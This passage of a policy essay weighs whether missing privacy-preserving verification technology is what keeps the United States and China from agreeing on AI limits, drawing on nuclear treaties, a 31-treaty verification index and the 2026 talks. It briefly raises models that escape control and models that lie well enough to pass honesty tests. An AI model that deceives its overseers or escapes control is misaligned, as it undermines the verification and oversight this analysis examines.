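Estimates of overhead have held up better. The reports on both OpenMined pilots cite a 2023 figure of under 5 per cent for the slowdown from protected AI chips, and NVIDIA's later measurements roughly agree. The computation needed for proofs of inference has fallen much faster than early systems suggested. Cankaya estimates that network taps would cost up to 1.5 per cent of the cost of a data centre, but this is untested because nobody has fitted out a site.

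The pilots also required people to spend time on legal agreements and code review, and that time is harder to estimate. Trask and colleagues conclude that it has replaced computing as the main obstacle. Google and its partners shortened the work by leaving some code uninspected. Rival states would probably insist on inspecting that code, and would have to do so again whenever the software changed.

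## Whether missing privacy technology is what prevents agreements

Researchers build privacy tools partly in the hope that rival states would then agree to limit AI. The boldest version of this hope treats missing privacy technology as the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would by itself make an agreement possible. It rests on four premises:

1. States would gain from an agreement.
2. They hold back because they fear that others would cheat undetected.
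3. They refuse the checks that would calm this fear, because the checks would expose their secrets.
4. Better tools could protect those secrets, and engineers can build them in time.

The claim fails if any of the four premises is false. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole claim would have only a 24 per cent chance. Few researchers defend it in full. In an optimistic April 2026 article in Lawfare, Ben Harack, lead author of the Oxford report, argues that verification is possible and worth starting now, but he does not argue that missing privacy technology is the only obstacle.

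### What states would gain

Harack expects verified rules to bring safety, peace and trade. A serious AI accident could threaten companies far from where it happened, as the Chernobyl accident did in the nuclear industry, so firms have a reason to want common safety rules and proof that their competitors follow them. Governments might want evidence that a rival is not using civilian data centres for military purposes or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Foreign customers would be more willing to buy a model that outsiders had checked.

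In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that such gains would sustain an agreement. He compares AI with greenhouse gases, where governments signed commitments and then missed them because the costs were immediate and the benefits were distant and shared. He thinks AI is harder still, because a state that breaks the agreement may gain a military advantage as well as an economic one, and that advantage grows as AI improves. Domestic politics would also work against restraint, because limits on AI could affect doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers, whereas giving up nuclear weapons disappoints few voters.

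Koonin's argument is strong against a cap on AI development but weaker against the rule in the running case, which would let both states keep building and selling models that pass the tests. Under that rule, a hospital would lose little beyond some delay.

A state that leads in AI may also have less to gain from an agreement than one that is behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours limits because it is behind in leading models and the chips to run them, and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. If so, the United States would be giving up more. It could still benefit overall if it feared accidents more than it valued its lead, or if the limits left the lead intact.

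### Whether fear of cheating holds states back

The sceptics supply some of the best evidence that fear of cheating matters. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and ignore it, while American law would hold American firms to its terms. They cite Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear treaties. Koonin likewise expects compliance to be visible to everyone in democracies and optional in authoritarian states.

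This is a convincing objection to unverified agreements. It also makes good verification more valuable to the United States, because foreign inspection helps most in countries whose own courts and journalists are least able to expose a violation.

Dodge and Hochberg reply that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against such an adversary. They point out that people could use the same model for legal work, phishing emails and protein design on a single day, and an inspector who counted the equipment would notice no change. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage.) Koonin similarly says that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like running a weather forecast.

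Both points hold for an observer outside the building, which is why researchers want to record and replay work inside it. This range of uses is a serious problem for rules on how people use a model, since the same weights do every job, but a much smaller one for a rule on which models a data centre may run. Dodge and Hochberg also say that nobody can inspect or cap computing time. That is an overstatement, because AI chips come from a handful of factories and large groups of them need a lot of power, though an accurate count would be difficult.

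Leaders' public statements give less support to the idea that fear of cheating is the obstacle. On 29 September 2026, President Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. That objection is to the harm from the limits themselves, so it would apply even if China complied perfectly. Leaders do not always give their real reasons, but a government whose main worry was cheating would have little reason to hide it.

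### Whether secrecy blocks the checks

The argument that secrecy prevents inspections rests on Coe and Vaynman's model and the historical evidence behind it. Baker's optimistic forecast, which draws on nuclear arms control, requires ways to check chips without exposing secrets, but it also requires states to build a partial inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once the political will existed. Baker therefore treats political will as a condition for putting the technology to full use.

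No government has publicly offered to let another inspect its data centres and been refused, so nobody has observed secrecy blocking an AI agreement. The closest evidence is indirect. Anthropic would not show a British parliamentary committee what it had shown METR, and the United States gave secrecy as one of several reasons for rejecting the biological weapons protocol. These cases make it likely that governments and firms would resist intrusive AI inspections, but they do not show that either would accept an agreement if the inspections revealed no secrets.

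### Whether the tools would arrive in time

Harack thinks confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started". He says the approach OpenMined tried with Anthropic and the British institute "could be applied at scale today", but that a more complete system would need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The trial he cites used GPT-2 and five rows of data, and none of the tools has yet been tested against a state trying to defeat it.

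He is more cautious about rival states than these statements suggest. He would use current products only for material of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, and says it might be foolhardy to bet on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in. For state secrets he proposes hashed records and a neutral data centre, neither of which exists yet for this purpose. So a domestic regulator could start now with a willing company, but two rival governments would have to wait until those are ready.

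The Oxford report that Harack led also ranks rules on data-centre computations as much easier to verify than rules on weapons. That ranking gives reason to hope that better privacy tools would help, but only with agreements about what happens in large, known buildings. An agreement on small devices, or on research that needs few chips, would remain hard to check for reasons that have little to do with privacy.

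### How much certainty a deal needs

Agreements depend less on new tools if states can accept some uncertainty. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw lessons from nuclear weapons for AI verification. They acknowledge that the available technology has limited nuclear verification, but say the main obstacles have been political. They advise against designing verification around the worst case, because fear of an adversary's possible capabilities never fully goes away and encourages costly preparations.

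A Verifier that is too cautious can lose an agreement that both states want. In the earlier numerical example, any chance of detection between 60 and 80 per cent at the less sensitive site suited both states, so insisting on 95 per cent would have prevented an agreement.

American officials adopted a middle position for the 1987 missile treaty. The negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. Applying that standard to the running case means asking what a state could do with the chips that inspectors missed, and how long its rival would need to respond. Two thousand unexplained chips may be tolerable, because they could serve an untested model to some officials and soldiers but not to a whole country.

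Nitze's standard is harder to meet for limits on training. A few dozen chips running for a year could exceed the strictest proposed threshold, and if the resulting model gave its owner a decisive advantage, there might be no time to respond. People who expect AI to bring such sudden advantages therefore have good reason to reject "good enough" verification. Those who expect slower change can accept it and would need fewer of the unfinished tools.

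### What a perfect privacy tool would leave unsolved

Several obstacles to an agreement would remain even if both governments had a perfect privacy tool that let inspectors check any declared computation and learn only whether it complied.

No tool can check a computation in a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. The Verifier has to find such sites through satellites, chip records, spies and whistleblowers. Privacy matters to this search only when the Verifier has already identified a suspicious building and its owner refuses entry because the building holds other secrets. Managed access could settle some of those disputes.

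A second obstacle is that some rules are hard to define well. Harack suggests that a state could show it was not building superintelligence, but to check this, negotiators would first have to agree on what separates a superintelligence project from other AI research. A limit on computation is easier to define, but it soon becomes outdated because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

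The agreement would also need good tests of dangerous abilities. Harack hopes that developers could use privacy tools to show that their models will not lie to customers and regulators in their written reasoning. A tool could prove that a model had passed an agreed test for lying, but this would not show that the model was honest if models that lie well could also pass. Koonin doubts that mandatory safety tests before release would work, because the risks are broad, one model has many uses, and the technology changes quickly. If he is right, the two states in the running case could verify compliance with their rule perfectly and still deploy dangerous models.

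**Enforcement.** Detecting violations deters cheating only if the Verifier is likely to respond. In the earlier example, complying was worth 20 points to the Prover and undetected cheating was worth 50. Suppose the Verifier catches every violation but acts on only half of them, perhaps because its allies object or its companies want to keep trading. Cheating is then worth an average of 25 points, still more than complying. The Verifier would have to act on at least 60 per cent of violations for cheating to be worth no more than complying.

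A state may be slow to act on a treaty violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. Dodge and Hochberg regard the difficulty of enforcement as one of the main reasons to reject AI arms control, and this part of their argument does not depend on what inspectors can see. Better privacy tools might help a little, since allies are more likely to support sanctions if they can check the evidence themselves, but a government must also be willing to bear the economic cost of imposing them.

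### A comparison of 31 treaties

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tests whether danger alone determines how closely states monitor each other, in which case the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest verification. It uses data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University and scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100.

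The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the most weight, at 2 each. Two others have a weight of 1.5 each: whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The last two have less weight. They are whether an independent body carries out the inspections and whether the treaty provides for states to use their own means of monitoring, such as satellites.

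| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
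| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the sea floor | 13.8 |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. But START I scored 40 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention, although both concern weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiations explains such outliers better than the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand equally strict checks of each other, whereas agreements among many states had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

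The index came out of a two-day research event, and its authors chose the weights themselves. They also published a tool that lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking changes. The scores describe what treaties provide for, but in a particular way. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17, even though it lets observers enter any station at any time. A high score also does not mean that a treaty held, as the end of the INF Treaty shows.

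The political explanation is plausible, but the index does not test it, because none of the six variables measures political conditions. Wan and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the scores. Vaynman and Volpe's theory also fits the outliers, because it implies that limits on missiles are much easier to check than limits on biotechnology. A missile treaty could therefore have stricter checks than a biotechnology treaty even if the politics were identical.

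The comparison is also limited because the index includes only agreements that states reached. It leaves out any negotiations that collapsed because one side feared spies, which are the cases needed to show how often secrecy prevents agreements. The index does show that danger has not been enough to produce strong verification, and that two rivals have sometimes accepted much more verification than large groups of states have. For AI, this gives some support to starting with the United States and China.

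### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first talks took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents at a meeting in New York that month. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out American export controls on chips, one of the main disputes between the two countries.

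After a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would keep talking and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

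An incident channel is useful if a model escapes control or an attack looks like the other government's work. It requires no inspections and reveals only what the sender chooses to report. Yet in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the two sides had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

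The two leaders also described their aims differently. Xi arrived for the September summit talks wanting safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him, as Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports.

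By November the American position had softened somewhat. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the subject of the running case, though sharing advice on tests is a much smaller step than letting a rival confirm the results.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails, but had not discussed what these should be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent told an interviewer that there was also an understanding about human involvement in major military action. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he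 said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for better communication on AI safety risks. It also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but does not mention AI verification. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of AI talks due that month.

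Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The consultant George Chen thinks the two governments may prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could also build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve from a joint American and Chinese project, published their paper through the Safe AI Forum. They discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and describe three complementary approaches based on oversight (roughly, inspection by people and institutions), proof (cryptographic evidence) and infrastructure (equipment built into chips and data centres). They also consider how the two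 countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

Shih and colleagues say that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, and that practical arrangements will need more testing and discussion with officials and industry. This is more cautious than claiming that missing tools prevent a deal. The paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a description of the problem, but it does not commit either government to anything.

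### Binding now, or binding once leaders want a deal

On this evidence, missing privacy technology is probably not what prevents an agreement now. Even a perfect privacy tool would not resolve Trump's objection that limits would hurt American companies, and the two governments have not yet defined a limit that the tool would help verify. They have also not adopted available measures that would expose few secrets, such as exchanging lists of their largest data centres or jointly testing an open-weight model.

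If both leaders decided that they wanted strict limits, the lack of privacy technology could become the main obstacle to an ambitious agreement, provided that the two sides had also solved the problems of definition, testing and enforcement. They could sign quickly and start by counting chips at declared sites, but they could not yet check what secret models were doing without exposing the models. They would have to accept that exposure, trust each other for several years, or settle for a weaker rule.

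Leaders could become interested in a deal before the privacy tools are ready, which is a good reason to develop them early. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that both leaders will become interested, and the tools take five years to build. Even if work starts today, there is a 41 per cent chance that the opportunity will come too soon. Panda and McKeon likewise advise preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts.

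Leaders may also show no interest because their advisers have told them that no agreement could be verified. In that case, the lack of tools would be part of the reason for their lack of interest, and a convincing demonstration might change minds. The events of 2026 cannot rule this out. The failure of governments to take small steps, such as listing data centres, does not rule it out either, because a list is of little use to a state that cannot find out what runs inside them.

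Nuclear history shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990. American officials said they could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, while many seismologists thought existing methods were adequate and suspected the officials were making an excuse. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later they agreed on detailed rules for checking the limit. Relations had also improved greatly by then, so the experiments may have solved a real technical problem or only given both governments an acceptable reason to drop the objection.

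Better evidence could come from privately asking officials in both countries which limits they would accept if verification were perfect and revealed nothing beyond compliance. If they named none, better tools would not be enough. The case for the technology would be much stronger if they named specific limits and said that inspections were what kept them from agreeing. Actual negotiations would provide even better evidence, especially if they stalled over access to data centres, because negotiators could then offer the reluctant state a method that protected its secrets and see whether it signed or raised another objection.

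The trial suggested earlier, of a shared facility without real secrets, would be an easier test and could take place before any such negotiation. A government that refused to take part could not plausibly blame the risk to its model weights. If a government took part and then asked what it would take to use the facility for real models, that would be the first direct sign that better tools can create political will.
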